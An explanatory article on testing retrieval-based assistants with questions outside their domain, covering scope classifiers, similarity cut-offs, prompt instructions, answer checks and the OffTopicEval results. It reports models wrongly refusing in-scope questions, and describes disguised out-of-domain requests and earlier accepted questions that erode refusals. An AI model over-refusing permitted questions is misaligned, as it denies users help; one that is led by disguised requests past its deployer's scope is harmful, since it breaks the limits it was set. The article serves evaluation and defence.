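# Testing how a language model built on a knowledge base handles questions outside its domain

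## What counts as a question outside the system's domain?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies in ordinary language. Many organisations now set up such a model to answer questions from a knowledge base, which is a fixed set of documents, records or linked facts, such as tax guidance, hospital procedures or statutes. But someone using a legal assistant may ask about a medicine, and the model will often give a reply that sounds competent. Developers and auditors therefore test the system with such questions. They record whether it identifies the question as outside its subject, whether it declines, whether any answer it gives is correct, and whether rewording the question changes the outcome. They first have to decide which questions are outside the domain, and they do not all use the same definition.

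### How a question travels through the system

A hypothetical assistant that answers tenants' questions about renting a home in Ontario, Canada, could have quite a small knowledge base. In *Train, Retrieve, or Both?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) divided the province's Residential Tenancies Act and its main regulation into 358 separately searchable provisions and tested how well a small model could cite the right one.

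The developer begins with a system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every question. For *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts for 21 special-purpose assistants. Each prompt gave the assistant a main role, lists of allowed and forbidden behaviours, a fallback reply for out-of-scope questions, and sample answers and refusals. A system prompt works only to the extent that the model follows it.

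In the most common design, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search comes next. Software converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of the stored passages. It picks the closest few, often five or ten, and places them in the model's input beside the question. The model then writes the reply. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the design its name, and their search step scored passages by a short rule:

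p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

Here x is the question, z is a passage, and q(x) and d(z) are their embeddings. The product is large when the two embeddings point the same way, and the sign ∝ means the scores are scaled to add up to one. The rule ranks passages only relative to each other, so some passage comes first for any question, however badly it fits. If a tenant asks the assistant about ibuprofen, the search still returns the nearest provisions, perhaps the ones on health and housing standards.

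The conventional pipeline retrieves text even for a question unrelated to the knowledge base, unless a developer adds a cut-off score or some other check on scope. Wu criticizes this in *Knowledge-as-Skill* (2026). Newer designs give the model a search tool and let it choose whether to search. Wu's version adds a short file that describes what the knowledge base covers, what it excludes and when to stop searching.

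Whatever the search returns, the model that writes the reply can still use its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. Lewis and colleagues noticed this early. When no retrieved passage contained the answer, their system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly on one standard question set, which they counted as an advantage over systems that can only copy out text. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the leading models of that time answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the retrieved passages were insufficient. They attributed most of these correct answers to knowledge from training, and some to lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions and to grading errors.

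That is welcome in a general search assistant but hazardous in one that reports what a statute contains, because parametric knowledge can also be wrong in a very specific way. When Asaria and colleagues gave their small model no passages to read, 81% of its citations were to provisions that do not exist. They had only 27 test questions, but the small sample is unlikely to explain a rate that high.

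Some knowledge bases hold tables or a graph of linked facts instead of text. *Logical Lease Litigation*, for instance, presents LogicLease (2025), a system for analysing New York landlord-tenant cases that combines language models with Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. In a structured system, a model usually translates the question into a formal query, which the database runs. In *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?*, Patidar, Faldu and colleagues (2022) call a question answerable if it has a valid query that returns a non-empty result. Suppose the tenancy assistant also had a table of yearly limits on rent increases. A question about a year missing from the table would give a valid query but an empty result. A question about ibuprofen would give no valid query, since the table has no column for drugs.

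The model that translates questions into queries can hide failures that a structured system would, in theory, make visible. *PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for "person with id 5" where the database did not settle who counted as a person. A model could read "person" as "actor" without mentioning the ambiguity and write a query that ran. The paper tested 16 recent models on 1,800 questions with flaws such as an ambiguity, a contradiction or a missing table. Under ordinary instructions, the best model noticed 49% of the flaws.

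### Four questions for a tenancy assistant

"How much notice must a landlord give before entering my flat?" is an in-domain question because the Act covers it and the developers built the assistant to answer questions like it.

The question "How many late payments does it take before the tribunal evicts a tenant?" is also about tenancy law, but the answer lies in past decisions, which a knowledge base of one Act and one regulation does not contain. An in-domain question whose answer is missing from the knowledge base is a knowledge-base gap. The answer may well exist elsewhere. *JusticeBot* (2023), a tool for landlord-tenant disputes in Quebec, shows users summaries of case law on what counts as frequently late. New gaps also appear over time. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) point out in *DeclineCraft* that a user may know of a newly passed law that is in neither the documents nor the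 model's training data. The assistant then has no grounds for telling the user that no such law exists.

A gap in the knowledge base is easy to confuse with a failed search. In the best configuration that Asaria and colleagues tried, the search placed the right provision among its top ten results for 89% of the questions. For the rest, the model tended to cite a provision on a neighbouring topic. The user sees a plausible answer with the wrong source whether the search missed the right text or the knowledge base never contained it. To study gaps, a tester has to check the documents themselves, not just the passages the search returned.

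If a tenant asks a tenancy assistant "How much ibuprofen can I take in a day?", the question is outside its domain because the developers did not build it to answer questions on that subject. A question about late payment is within the domain, even if the knowledge base lacks the tribunal decisions needed to answer it. Adding those decisions would make the assistant better at its job, while adding a drug database would make it a different product. The assistant should tell a tenant who asks about late payment that the question is reasonable and that the decisions are held elsewhere, but tell one who asks about ibuprofen that this is the wrong place to ask. *PassiveQA* (2026) describes a system whose refusals give one explanation when the topic is absent from the knowledge base and another when the topic is present but the needed information is missing.

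A question can be partly inside the system's domain and partly outside it. For example, a tenant might ask a legal assistant, "There is mould in my son's bedroom and his asthma is worse. Does the landlord have to remove it, and should I increase his inhaler dose?" A good reply answers the legal question, declines to advise on the dose and sends the parent to a doctor or pharmacist. Refusing the whole question would wrongly deny the tenant legal help, while answering all of it would mean giving medical advice about a child. A test that records only "answered" or "refused" cannot credit the good reply. The two parts are not always easy to separate, since the danger to the child's health may affect what the landlord has to do.

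### Three ways to draw the boundary

These labels rest on the developer's stated purpose, which is one possible boundary. Lei and colleagues use it: the instructions in the system prompt divide all possible questions into those the assistant should take and those it should refuse. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, also start from what the deployer wants, but they draw the line through the system's replies. For a health-advice chatbot, the domain is the set of all sentences that belong in answers to health questions. Outside it they mark off a forbidden set, such as help with tax fraud, and leave harmless gibberish alone. (Their aim is domain certification, a mathematical ceiling on the probability of each forbidden reply.)

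Others draw the boundary around the content of the knowledge base. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) defines a question as out-of-domain when the knowledge base cannot support an answer to it. This definition is practical because software can compare a question with the documents, and nobody has to interpret a statement of purpose. It also puts the late-payment question in the same class as the ibuprofen question. It ignores the questioner's motive, however. The team found that the knowledge base could answer some of the hostile messages that 4chan users had sent to a chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines, so they had to label a sample of 201 by hand.

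The third boundary is what users may reasonably expect, which depends heavily on the interface. JusticeBot's users say whether they are a landlord or a tenant and then pick their problem from a list of issues the tool can handle, so they cannot ask about ibuprofen. Users given an empty text box have to infer the scope from the page title and their experience with other chatbots.

Suppose the tenancy developer's instructions allow explanations of the law but forbid drafting documents, and a tenant asks, "What should I write in the notice to my landlord that I'm moving out?"

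| Question | Stated purpose | Content of the knowledge base | Reasonable expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the landlord enters | inside | inside | inside |
| Late payments before eviction | inside | outside | inside |
| Wording of a moving-out notice | outside | inside | inside |
| Daily limit for ibuprofen | outside | outside | outside |

The Act sets out what a tenant's notice must contain, so the documents support a good answer and most tenants would expect one, but the instructions forbid it. If the assistant declines, its reply counts as correct in a test labelled from the instructions and as a wrong refusal in a test labelled from the documents. A refusal rate therefore means little without knowing which boundary the testers used. The content of the knowledge base is a good guide to whether the system can give a supported answer, but whether it should answer depends on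 its purpose. The developer's written instructions are the better reference for that, if only because they were fixed before the test began. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues themselves treat support in the knowledge base and permission under policy as separate conditions, and would have the system answer only when both hold.

### Two standards for a right reply

One can judge a reply by whether it is true and whether the system's purpose permits it. Suppose the tenancy assistant gives the correct daily limit for ibuprofen. The reply is true, but it is not permitted if the developer confined the assistant to tenancy law. It would be permitted if the developer also allowed general safety information. A reply that cites the wrong provision on landlords' visits is false, even though the subject is permitted.

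Ratings gathered by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues suggest that checking accuracy alone may reveal little. They put 150 in-domain questions and 150 of the 4chan messages to a COVID-19 assistant, and people rated the replies from 1 to 5. Average correctness was 4.43 for the in-domain questions and 4.38 for the 4chan messages, a difference well within chance, but relevance fell from 4.71 to 4.37. In a smaller trial with an assistant on substance use, relevance fell further, from 3.03 to 2.31, and correctness again did not change significantly. The COVID-19 assistant's knowledge base could answer some of the 4chan messages, so the drop in its relevance may be larger for questions that are truly outside its domain.

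A developer may restrict the source of an answer as well as its subject. If the model answers the late-payment question correctly from its training, a developer who wants every answer to rest on the documents would still call that a fault, even though the subject is allowed. *RAGShaper* (2026) takes this strict approach in its evaluation prompt, which tells the model to admit that information is missing after more than five failed attempts to find it. Thakur and colleagues accept answers from either the documents or the model's training, and expect the model to admit ignorance only when both fall short.

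Developers of regulated software have particular reasons to care whether a model is permitted to answer a question. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) considers an assistant in a clinical research platform whose declared job is to answer questions about configuring the software. If the assistant gives a user a diagnosis on request, Zhou counts the reply as a failure "even if the information is technically correct", because it may breach regulation, professional norms or the institution's own policy. Zhou's framework is a proposal, not a regulator's rule. A developer who has to show that a product is safe gathers evidence for its declared function. Nobody has checked the assistant's diagnoses, so one correct diagnosis gives no assurance about the next. Emde and colleagues add that a deployer may have a legal duty to validate its model, and that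 validation is "challenging, if not impossible" when the model may talk about anything.

Lei and colleagues go further and argue that an assistant which answers a forbidden but harmless question "has fundamentally lost control", which they take as a sign of worse lapses to come. That is plausible, but the lapse alone doesn't show it. A model that answers a stray exam question because it generally tries to be helpful may still refuse to reveal a customer's records, and only a test that asks for such records can show whether it does.

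## How does a system recognise that a question is outside its domain?

A developer can check at four points whether a question is within the system's domain. A classifier can examine the question before any search. After the search, software can measure how closely the retrieved passages match the question. The developer can also use the system prompt to instruct the model to decline questions outside the domain, and a final check can examine the answer before the user sees it. The user sees much the same refusal whichever check produced it, so a tester has to log each check's decision. Otherwise, the tester may not notice that one check never refuses anything, because the system as a whole still performs well.

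### A classifier before the search

A scope classifier labels each question in-domain or out-of-domain, usually with a probability. If the label is out-of-domain, the system sends a fixed message without searching the knowledge base. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, uses a scope classifier called a question router. Testing the classifier on its own is easy, because the tester only has to give it labelled questions and count the errors.

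Before today's chatbots, assistants sorted each request into one of a fixed list of "intents", such as transferring money. A classifier that knew only those intents would assign one to every request, even a request that fitted none of them. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a data set of 22,500 requests covering 150 intents and another 1,200 that fitted none. Developers still use it, now under the name CLINC150. It is hard because the out-of-scope requests resemble the in-scope ones. For example, sending a text to mom is in scope, but creating a contact for her is not. BERT, an early language model, sorted the in-scope requests with at least 96% accuracy, while the best system recognised only 66% of the out-of-scope ones. Even when the team asked people for out-of-scope requests, only about 69%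 of the results fell outside the 150 intents.

A general-purpose language model now does much better on outside requests, without training on the data set. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the list of intents and allowed it to reply that a request was out of scope. It recognised 85.6% of the 1,000 outside requests in the test, while RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model trained on the data, recognised 58.1%. But Claude also wrongly refused more of the 4,500 inside requests, about 158 compared with about 11 for RoBERTa, as calculated from the paper's scores. Claude took about a second per request and RoBERTa took 2.4 milliseconds.

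An intent classifier needs a list of tasks, which an assistant for open questions doesn't have. A topic guardrail instead compares the question with a description of the assistant's subject, so one guardrail can serve many assistants. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) describe one that Singapore's Government Technology Agency has used internally since September 2024. They used GPT-4o to generate more than two million pairs of system prompts and user questions, about half of them off-topic, and trained small classifiers on some of the pairs. On generated questions held back for testing, the best classifier caught 99% of the off-topic ones, and 99% of the questions it flagged were off-topic. It did nearly as well on questions generated by other language models.

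Real users' questions are harder to sort. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Fence*, tested guardrails on 200 real questions to a JPMorgan chatbot about a cash-management product. Human annotators had labelled 46 of them off-topic. The team trained a small model on 250 real on-topic questions and 250 invented off-topic ones. It labelled 76% of the test questions correctly, and GPT-5.2, given written instructions, 72%. A guardrail that accepted every question would have scored 77%.

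Accuracy is a poor measure here because most of the questions were on-topic. The team also reports macro F1, which scores the on-topic and off-topic questions separately and averages the two, so a guardrail cannot do well by ignoring the smaller group. The trained model scored 0.66 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.45. Together with the accuracy figures, these scores imply that the trained model caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic questions and wrongly refused about 24 of the 154 on-topic ones, while GPT-5.2 caught about 2 and wrongly refused about 12. GPT-5.2 could probably do better, since another language model wrote its instructions, and someone who knew which questions the bank counted as off-topic might have written better ones. But even the trained model's result is far below the figure of around 99% that a developer will see before launch, when all the test questions are invented.

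### Four detectors and a vaccine chatbot

Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025), who also collected the ratings of the COVID-19 assistant, tested four kinds of detector for keeping out-of-domain questions away from it in *Simple Methods Defend RAG Systems Well Against Real-World Attacks*. One was GPT-4o, which received examples of questions inside and outside the domain and had to classify each new question as one or the other.

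The other detectors work on the question's embedding. They use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the stored documents' embeddings vary most, and keep only some of those directions, so a few coordinates can represent each question. One group then looks for labelled training questions within a set distance and takes the majority label, or rejects the question if there are none. A regression detector instead learns how much weight to give each coordinate.

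The fourth kind, neural collapse, retrains a small language model until in-domain questions form tight clusters and out-of-domain questions lie at right angles to all of them. It accepts a question x if

S(x) ≥ τ

where S(x) adds the model's confidence in the best-fitting cluster to a measure of how well the question lines up with the clusters in general. The team set the cut-off τ so that 95% of the in-domain training questions passed. This fixes the wrong refusals at about 5% on the training data and leaves open how many outside questions the detector will catch.

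All the embedding methods did well when the outside questions came from unrelated fields. Across 16 subjects, regression separated a subject's own questions from the rest with about 95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Law was among the hardest subjects, at about 90%.

The results were different for messages that 4chan users had sent to the vaccine chatbot. The team trained the detectors on COVID-19 questions and on hostile questions written by GPT-4o, then tested them on the 201 messages that they had labelled by hand. Regression was right 57–58% of the time and neural collapse 62%. Several of the neighbour-based detectors reached about 77%, but two of these rejected all 201 messages because they found no neighbours for any of them. The best detector got only one more message right than those two.

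In a final test, the team ran detectors on the questions and messages from its ratings study. GPT-4o caught 89 of the 150 4chan messages and wrongly refused 24 of the 150 COVID-19 questions. The best of the simpler detectors caught 48 and wrongly refused 16. That is a large gap in messages caught, though the paper calls the two detectors comparable and the simpler one is cheaper and faster.

The true gap is uncertain, because this count treats every 4chan message as out-of-domain. In the hand-labelled sample, about 23% were in-domain. If the same share held here, about 35 of the 150 messages were in-domain, and some of the apparent misses were correct decisions. The reply ratings also suggest this, since people rated replies to messages that GPT-4o had let through as more relevant (4.59 out of 5) than replies to messages it had caught (4.24).

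### A threshold on similarity

The search step already gives each passage a similarity score, and a developer can use the best score as a scope check:

answer if max sim(q, z) ≥ τ, otherwise refuse

Here sim(q, z) is the similarity between the question q and a passage z, usually the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and the maximum is over all passages. The check takes almost no computation. A developer can test it on its own by running the search on a set of labelled questions, saving the top score for each, and then trying different cut-offs without generating any replies.

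Suppose the developer of the tenancy assistant does this with 100 out-of-domain and 100 in-domain questions and gets these (invented) results:

| Cut-off τ | Out-of-domain questions refused | In-domain questions wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 62 | 2 |
| 0.55 | 84 | 7 |
| 0.65 | 95 | 21 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.45 to 0.55 adds 22 correct refusals and 5 wrong ones. Raising it to 0.65 adds another 11 correct refusals and 14 wrong ones. The second increase looks even worse in actual use, because most people who open a tenancy assistant have a question about tenancy. If 900 of every 1,000 questions are in-domain, the second increase correctly refuses 11 more questions and wrongly refuses 126 more.

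The same trade-off applies to any classifier that returns a probability. Chua and colleagues report that users of their guardrail typically set it to refuse questions whose probability of being off-topic exceeds a cut-off between 0.4 and 0.6, and they recommend adjusting the cut-off with real questions in a pilot. A developer can't reuse this cut-off for similarity scores, or reuse a similarity cut-off with a different embedding model, because the scales differ.

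Similarity is also sometimes a poor guide to whether the system can answer a question. "How much notice must my employer give before dismissing me?" is about employment law, but it shares much of its wording with the provisions on a landlord's notice and may well pass. The question about late payments and eviction will probably pass too, because the Act discusses late payment but doesn't contain the answer. And a tenant who types "can he just walk in??" may get a refusal because the message is so unlike the language of a statute.

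Chua and colleagues tried a fixed cut-off, refusing any question whose similarity to the system prompt fell below it. This caught only 42% of the off-topic questions, though 97% of the refusals were correct. The similarity scores separated off-topic from on-topic questions better than the 42% suggests. In a random pair with one of each, the off-topic question had the lower score 89% of the time. A higher cut-off would therefore have caught many more off-topic questions, but it would also have wrongly refused more on-topic ones.

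A cut-off can also fail when the developer has few examples to set it with. Larson and colleagues applied a cut-off to the probabilities from Rasa, a toolkit for building chatbots, and it caught 31% of the outside requests. When they halved the number of training requests per intent, it caught 1%. It seems wise to repeat the test after any change to the documents, the embedding model or the way the software splits the text into passages.

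### Instructions to the model

The third check is a passage in the system prompt that instructs the model which questions to decline. It needs no extra software, and it can handle the parent who asks about both mould and an inhaler dose, whereas a classifier can only let that question through or block it. GPT-4o, given only instructions, caught 97% of the off-topic questions in the set invented by Chua and colleagues, and 94% of its refusals were correct. These results are close to those of the trained classifier.

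The drawback is that the same model decides whether to answer and writes the answer, so the developer has no score to adjust and can only change the wording of the prompt. Rewording it can change the refusal rate considerably. The retrieved passages may also influence the decision. To test the instructions alone, a tester can switch off the other checks and ask the model the same questions twice, once with the usual passages and once with none.

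Models may also have trouble with scope rules that have conditions. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested how well ten leading language models and five specialised guard models applied written policies to conversations, and found them "far from reliable", especially where one rule depended on another. Its policies concern matters such as fraud and privacy, not subject scope, but scope rules can have the same structure. For example, the developer of a tenancy assistant might forbid it to draft documents other than the standard notice forms, which it may draft only for tenants.

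### A check on the finished answer

A system can make its last check after the model has written its reply. *Customer Service Policy Guardrail*, a tutorial from the software company Mozilla.ai, uses a language model to apply a plain-English policy to both the customer's message and the assistant's answer. It advises developers to be specific about what to allow and reject, to keep the policy under about 500 words and to test edge cases.

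Checking the reply catches problems that don't appear in the question. The system should accept the parent's question about mould but block a reply that contains an inhaler dose. Domain certification, the method of Emde and colleagues, also works on replies.

Such a check judges only the subject of a reply, so a false statement about landlords passes. A strict check may block a good refusal because it mentions ibuprofen, and a lax one may accept medical advice that begins with a remark about the Act. The user also has to wait for the whole reply before seeing any of it. A developer can test the check alone on a file of saved, hand-labelled replies that includes proper refusals and replies that are half in scope. There is less evidence on how well checking replies works than on checking questions. Lakara and colleagues define their off-topic guardrail for both, but their results cover only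 questions.

Many systems combine several of these checks, which increases both correct and wrong refusals. Suppose a system refuses a question if either of two checks flags it, and each check catches 80% of out-of-domain questions and wrongly flags 4% of in-domain ones. If their errors were unrelated, the pair would catch 96% of out-of-domain questions and wrongly refuse nearly 8% of in-domain ones. In practice, both checks are likely to get the same borderline questions wrong, so both figures would be lower. Measuring how much lower requires testing the whole system.

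### When the knowledge base is a table or a graph

A structured knowledge base allows a different kind of check, because the system can find out whether a question fits the database at all. Suppose the tenancy assistant has a graph of tribunal orders, and a tenant asks, "Has the tribunal made any orders against Northgate Rentals?" (an invented company). The system goes through four steps:

1. It matches the names in the question to entries in the graph. "Northgate Rentals" becomes the company's entry, and "orders against" becomes the relation that links an order to a landlord.
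2. It writes a formal query. In SPARQL, a language for querying graphs of linked facts, the core of the query could be `SELECT ?order WHERE { ?order :madeAgainst :NorthgateRentals }`, which requests every order linked to that company. For a knowledge base made of tables, the system would write the query in SQL.
3. The database runs the query.
4. The system reads the result and puts it into words.

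A question about ibuprofen ought to stop at the first step, but a model trained to turn questions into queries will tend to produce one anyway from whatever entries look closest. (Graph-based RAG, which uses the graph only to find text for the model to read, may leave no query result to inspect.)

The query about Northgate Rentals can return an empty list for three reasons. The tribunal may never have made an order against the company, or it may have made one that nobody has entered in the graph. The query may also be badly formed, for instance if the system picked another company with a similar name, or reversed the relation and searched for things the company had been "made against". The system cannot tell from the empty list which of these happened. Rephrasing the query as a yes-or-no question does not help, since the database then returns "false" in all three cases.

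An empty list can mean "no" or "not recorded", depending on what the developer assumes about the data. Under the closed-world assumption, any fact missing from the database is false. That suits a complete record, such as an airline's list of sold seats, where any seat not listed is free. Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact is unknown. That suits Wikidata, a public graph that volunteers are still filling in.

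SPARQL and SQL return whatever matches, and the developer has to decide whether the absence of a match means "no" (the closed-world assumption) or "unknown" (the open-world assumption). If one year is missing from the assistant's table of limits on rent increases, a closed-world reading is that no limit applied that year, and a tenant might accept an unlawful increase. A developer can mark which parts of the data are complete, let the assistant answer "no" only there, and have it reply elsewhere that it has no record. Neither assumption helps when a query is badly formed and searches for the wrong thing.

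*The benefits of query-based KGQA systems for complex and temporal questions* (Alekseev, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods for rejecting faulty SPARQL queries, using four sets of questions about facts in Wikidata. In the first, GPT-4o answers directly and declines when it cannot. The second runs the generated query and discards it if it fails or returns nothing. The third adds a filter before the query is written, which looks up the matched entries in the graph and stops if none of them has any of the matched relations. The table gives the percentage of incorrect queries that each method caught.

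| Method | RuBQ 2.0 | LC-QuAD 2.0 | QALD-10 | PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o asked to decline | 0.0 | 29.7 | 11.4 | 21.9 |
| Discarding failed and empty queries | 41.9 | 51.3 | 27.3 | 40.1 |
| Filter added | 84.5 | 72.6 | 66.3 | 61.3 |

The filter clearly helps, and it works as a scope check because it tests whether the thing has that sort of property. (The GPT-4o row is not quite comparable, since that model answered questions instead of writing queries.) Even with the filter, 15% to 39% of the incorrect queries got through. These are the worst cases for a user, because a wrong query that returns a result looks just like a right one.

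The study's main weakness is that it does not count the correct queries each method rejected, so a method that rejected everything would score 100% in this table. The team's own models gave fully correct answers to fewer than half the questions in every set, so most of the rejected queries were probably wrong, but a more accurate system might reject more correct ones. The method also treats every empty result as an error, so it can never answer "none". Similarly, if the graph holds no orders against Northgate Rentals, the company's entry has no relation for orders, and the filter may block a reasonable question about them before the system writes a query.

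In *Iterative Repair with Weak Verifiers for Few-shot Transfer in KBQA with Unanswerability*, Sawhney, Yadav and colleagues (2024) measured how reliably an empty result indicates a bad query. They checked about 100 cases by hand and found that this sign was right in 67.8% of them. Its accuracy could hardly have been much higher, because about a quarter of the questions had a valid query that correctly returned nothing.

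A different check worked better. The team had a language model translate the query back into an English question and compare it with the user's question. This comparison gave the right verdict 93.6% of the time. For Northgate Rentals, the translation would reveal a query about the wrong company, whether or not the query returned anything. In a small trial with 50 unanswerable questions, the full system handled 62% correctly, compared with 10% without this check. The team used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so a current model would probably score differently. If a query passes the check but returns nothing, either the answer is "none" or the information was not recorded, and the developer has to know how complete the data is to tell which.

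## Do models decline questions that plainly belong to another field?

A question about ibuprofen should be easy for a tenancy assistant to decline. In September 2025, Lei and colleagues published a large test of such unrelated questions. They gave each model a system prompt but no knowledge base, classifier or final check, so the results show how well instructions work alone. The best models at the time declined nearly all out-of-domain questions, while some cheaper ones answered most of them. Requests closer to an assistant's own subject are harder, and models released in 2026 still get many of them wrong.

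### The test and its score

The 21 assistants in OffTopicEval do the sort of work a support desk does. BankHelper explains how to activate a card, HRHelper answers questions about pay and leave, and TripPlanner suggests itineraries. None gives legal information. ChatGPT-5 wrote 50 in-domain questions for each assistant. Three annotators checked the questions, and the team replaced any that an annotator judged out of domain.

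The out-of-domain questions came from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from anatomy to world religions. The team chose 3,351 short questions, leaving out topics such as moral disputes, where the answer may be a matter of opinion, and asked every assistant the same ones. In a second set, the team disguised these questions as in-domain requests. All the questions also had Chinese and Hindi versions. The team tested 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and six closed models, which are available only through the developer's service.

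The paper combines the results into one score:

score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

Here A is the acceptance rate for in-domain questions, and R is the average of the refusal rates for undisguised and disguised out-of-domain questions. This is the harmonic mean of A and R, which stays close to the lower of the two. An assistant that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that answers everything. GPT-5 accepted 99.05% of in-domain questions and refused 98.38% of the undisguised exam questions and 63.35% of the disguised ones:

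R = (98.38 + 63.35) / 2 = 80.87

score = 2 × 99.05 × 80.87 / (99.05 + 80.87) = 89.04

### Results in English

The table gives percentages for nine of the models, with the score in the last column.

| Model | In-domain accepted | Undisguised refused | Disguised refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
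| Mistral 24B | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8 | 97.6 | 92.7 | 77.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.5 | 25.5 | 1.6 | 23.8 |

The refusal rate for undisguised questions matters most for a question like the one about ibuprofen. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Qwen-3 235B all refused at least 95% of these while accepting nearly all the in-domain questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small and cheap model, refused only 7.9%, so with the same instructions it would answer almost any exam question a customer typed in.

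The paper calls all the open-weight models "highly operationally unsafe", but that verdict depends heavily on the disguised questions. These make up half of R, so a model that refuses every undisguised question but no disguised ones can score at most 66.7. If the score counted only undisguised questions, Qwen-3 235B would get 99.2 instead of 77.8, and Claude 3.5 Haiku would get 14.6 instead of 60.1. A developer who mainly expects honest mistakes from users would rank the models differently from one who expects deliberate manipulation.

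Oddly, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused the disguised questions ten times as often as the undisguised ones. Perhaps the disguise looked suspicious, while a bare exam question looked harmless. The paper doesn't investigate this.

A model can also get a good refusal rate by refusing too much. GPT-4o mini refused 35% of the questions it was supposed to answer and Mistral 24B refused 27%. Mistral still scored higher than Qwen-3 235B, which wrongly refused only 1%.

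Differences of a few points between the best models probably mean little. A small language model checked that each exam question was out of domain by comparing it with the system prompt of one randomly chosen assistant, but the team then put the question to all 21 assistants. A geography question that is out of domain for BankHelper could be in domain for TripPlanner, whose instructions allow general knowledge about destinations. Some answers counted as failures may therefore be reasonable.

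Refusal rates also vary widely between assistants. Llama-3.3 70B refused 99.6% of the undisguised questions as HRHelper but averaged 69.7% across all 21 roles, so it must have refused far fewer in some of the others. A developer can't assume that a model's average will hold for a new assistant.

### Chinese and Hindi

Some of the paper's scores for Chinese and Hindi do not match its formula. For example, the paper gives Gemma-3 27B a score of 22.3 in Chinese, but applying the formula to the acceptance and refusal rates printed beside it gives 45.1, so the rates are more useful than the scores.

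Qwen-3 235B refused about 99% of undisguised questions in English, Chinese and Hindi. Gemma-3 27B refused 94% in English but only 50% in Chinese and 63% in Hindi, and Llama-3.3 70B dropped from 70% in English to about 55% in the other two. The paper's tests of possible remedies include a second set of baseline figures, in which Gemma and Llama also refused less often in Chinese and Hindi than in English. Phi-4's refusal rate for undisguised questions in Chinese is 80% in one set and 59% in the other, and the paper does not explain the difference.

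Disguised questions followed a different pattern. Qwen-3 235B refused 29% of them in English and 62% in Hindi, possibly because translation made some of the disguises less effective. Some models refused more questions of every kind in Hindi. Mistral 24B, for example, accepted only 49% of in-domain questions in Hindi, compared with 73% in English. An assistant that serves people in several languages therefore needs both in-domain and out-of-domain tests in each language.

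### Models that reason before replying

Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, which might help them compare the question with their instructions. Lei and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen-3 with and without reasoning. The table gives the percentage of undisguised English questions that each refused.

| Qwen-3 size | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 32B | 96.5 | 37.9 |
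| 30B | 81.9 | 99.5 |
| 14B | 98.6 | 60.5 |
| 8B | 99.0 | 47.7 |
| 4B | 59.6 | 92.1 |
| 1.7B | 18.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.6B | 36.7 | 9.9 |

On average, reasoning lowered the refusal rate from 70% to 50%. The paper suggests that reasoning may lead a model to justify answering a request it should refuse. That could explain why the five sizes got worse, but not why the 30B and 4B models got so much better.

Another possible explanation is that how a developer trained the model may affect refusals more than whether it reasons. For the 30B and 4B sizes, the team used two separate releases, one built to reason and one built to reply directly. For the other five, the paper lists a single release, which presumably ran in both modes. Refusals fell with reasoning in those five sizes but rose in the 30B and 4B sizes, though two cases are too few to settle the matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before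 it replies, refused 99.9% of the undisguised questions.

A developer should repeat the scope test after changing a model's reasoning setting. After such a change, the 8B model went from refusing nearly every exam question to answering about half of them, with the same instructions.

### After one accepted question

These results come from single questions, but people usually ask an assistant several in a row. A model receives the earlier conversation along with each new question, so an answer it has already given to an off-topic question may act as an example to follow.

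To test this, the team began HRHelper conversations with a disguised question the model had previously accepted, then asked another out-of-domain question. Llama-3.3 70B had refused 99.6% of undisguised questions when they came first, but only 53.0% after the accepted one. Phi-4's refusal rate fell from 87.6% to 58.7%, and Qwen-3 30B's from 99.9% to 80.6%. The rates for Gemma-3 27B and Mistral 24B hardly changed. For disguised questions, refusal rates fell in all five models, by 25 to 66 percentage points.

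The team tested only one assistant this way, and it may not be typical. Llama-3.3 70B, acting as HRHelper, had at first refused 69% of disguised questions, compared with 4% across all 21 assistants, so its refusal rate could fall unusually far.

An ordinary conversation can also weaken refusals, though perhaps less. In a separate test with BankHelper, the team put in-domain questions before the out-of-domain one. Qwen-3 still refused about 99% of undisguised questions, while Gemma and Mistral changed their decision on roughly 3–6% of them.

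*Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) is broader, with 300 policies from 30 areas of business. It found that models followed the policies much less well over several turns. But its tester was trying to make them fail, so the result is little guide to how quickly refusals weaken with ordinary users.

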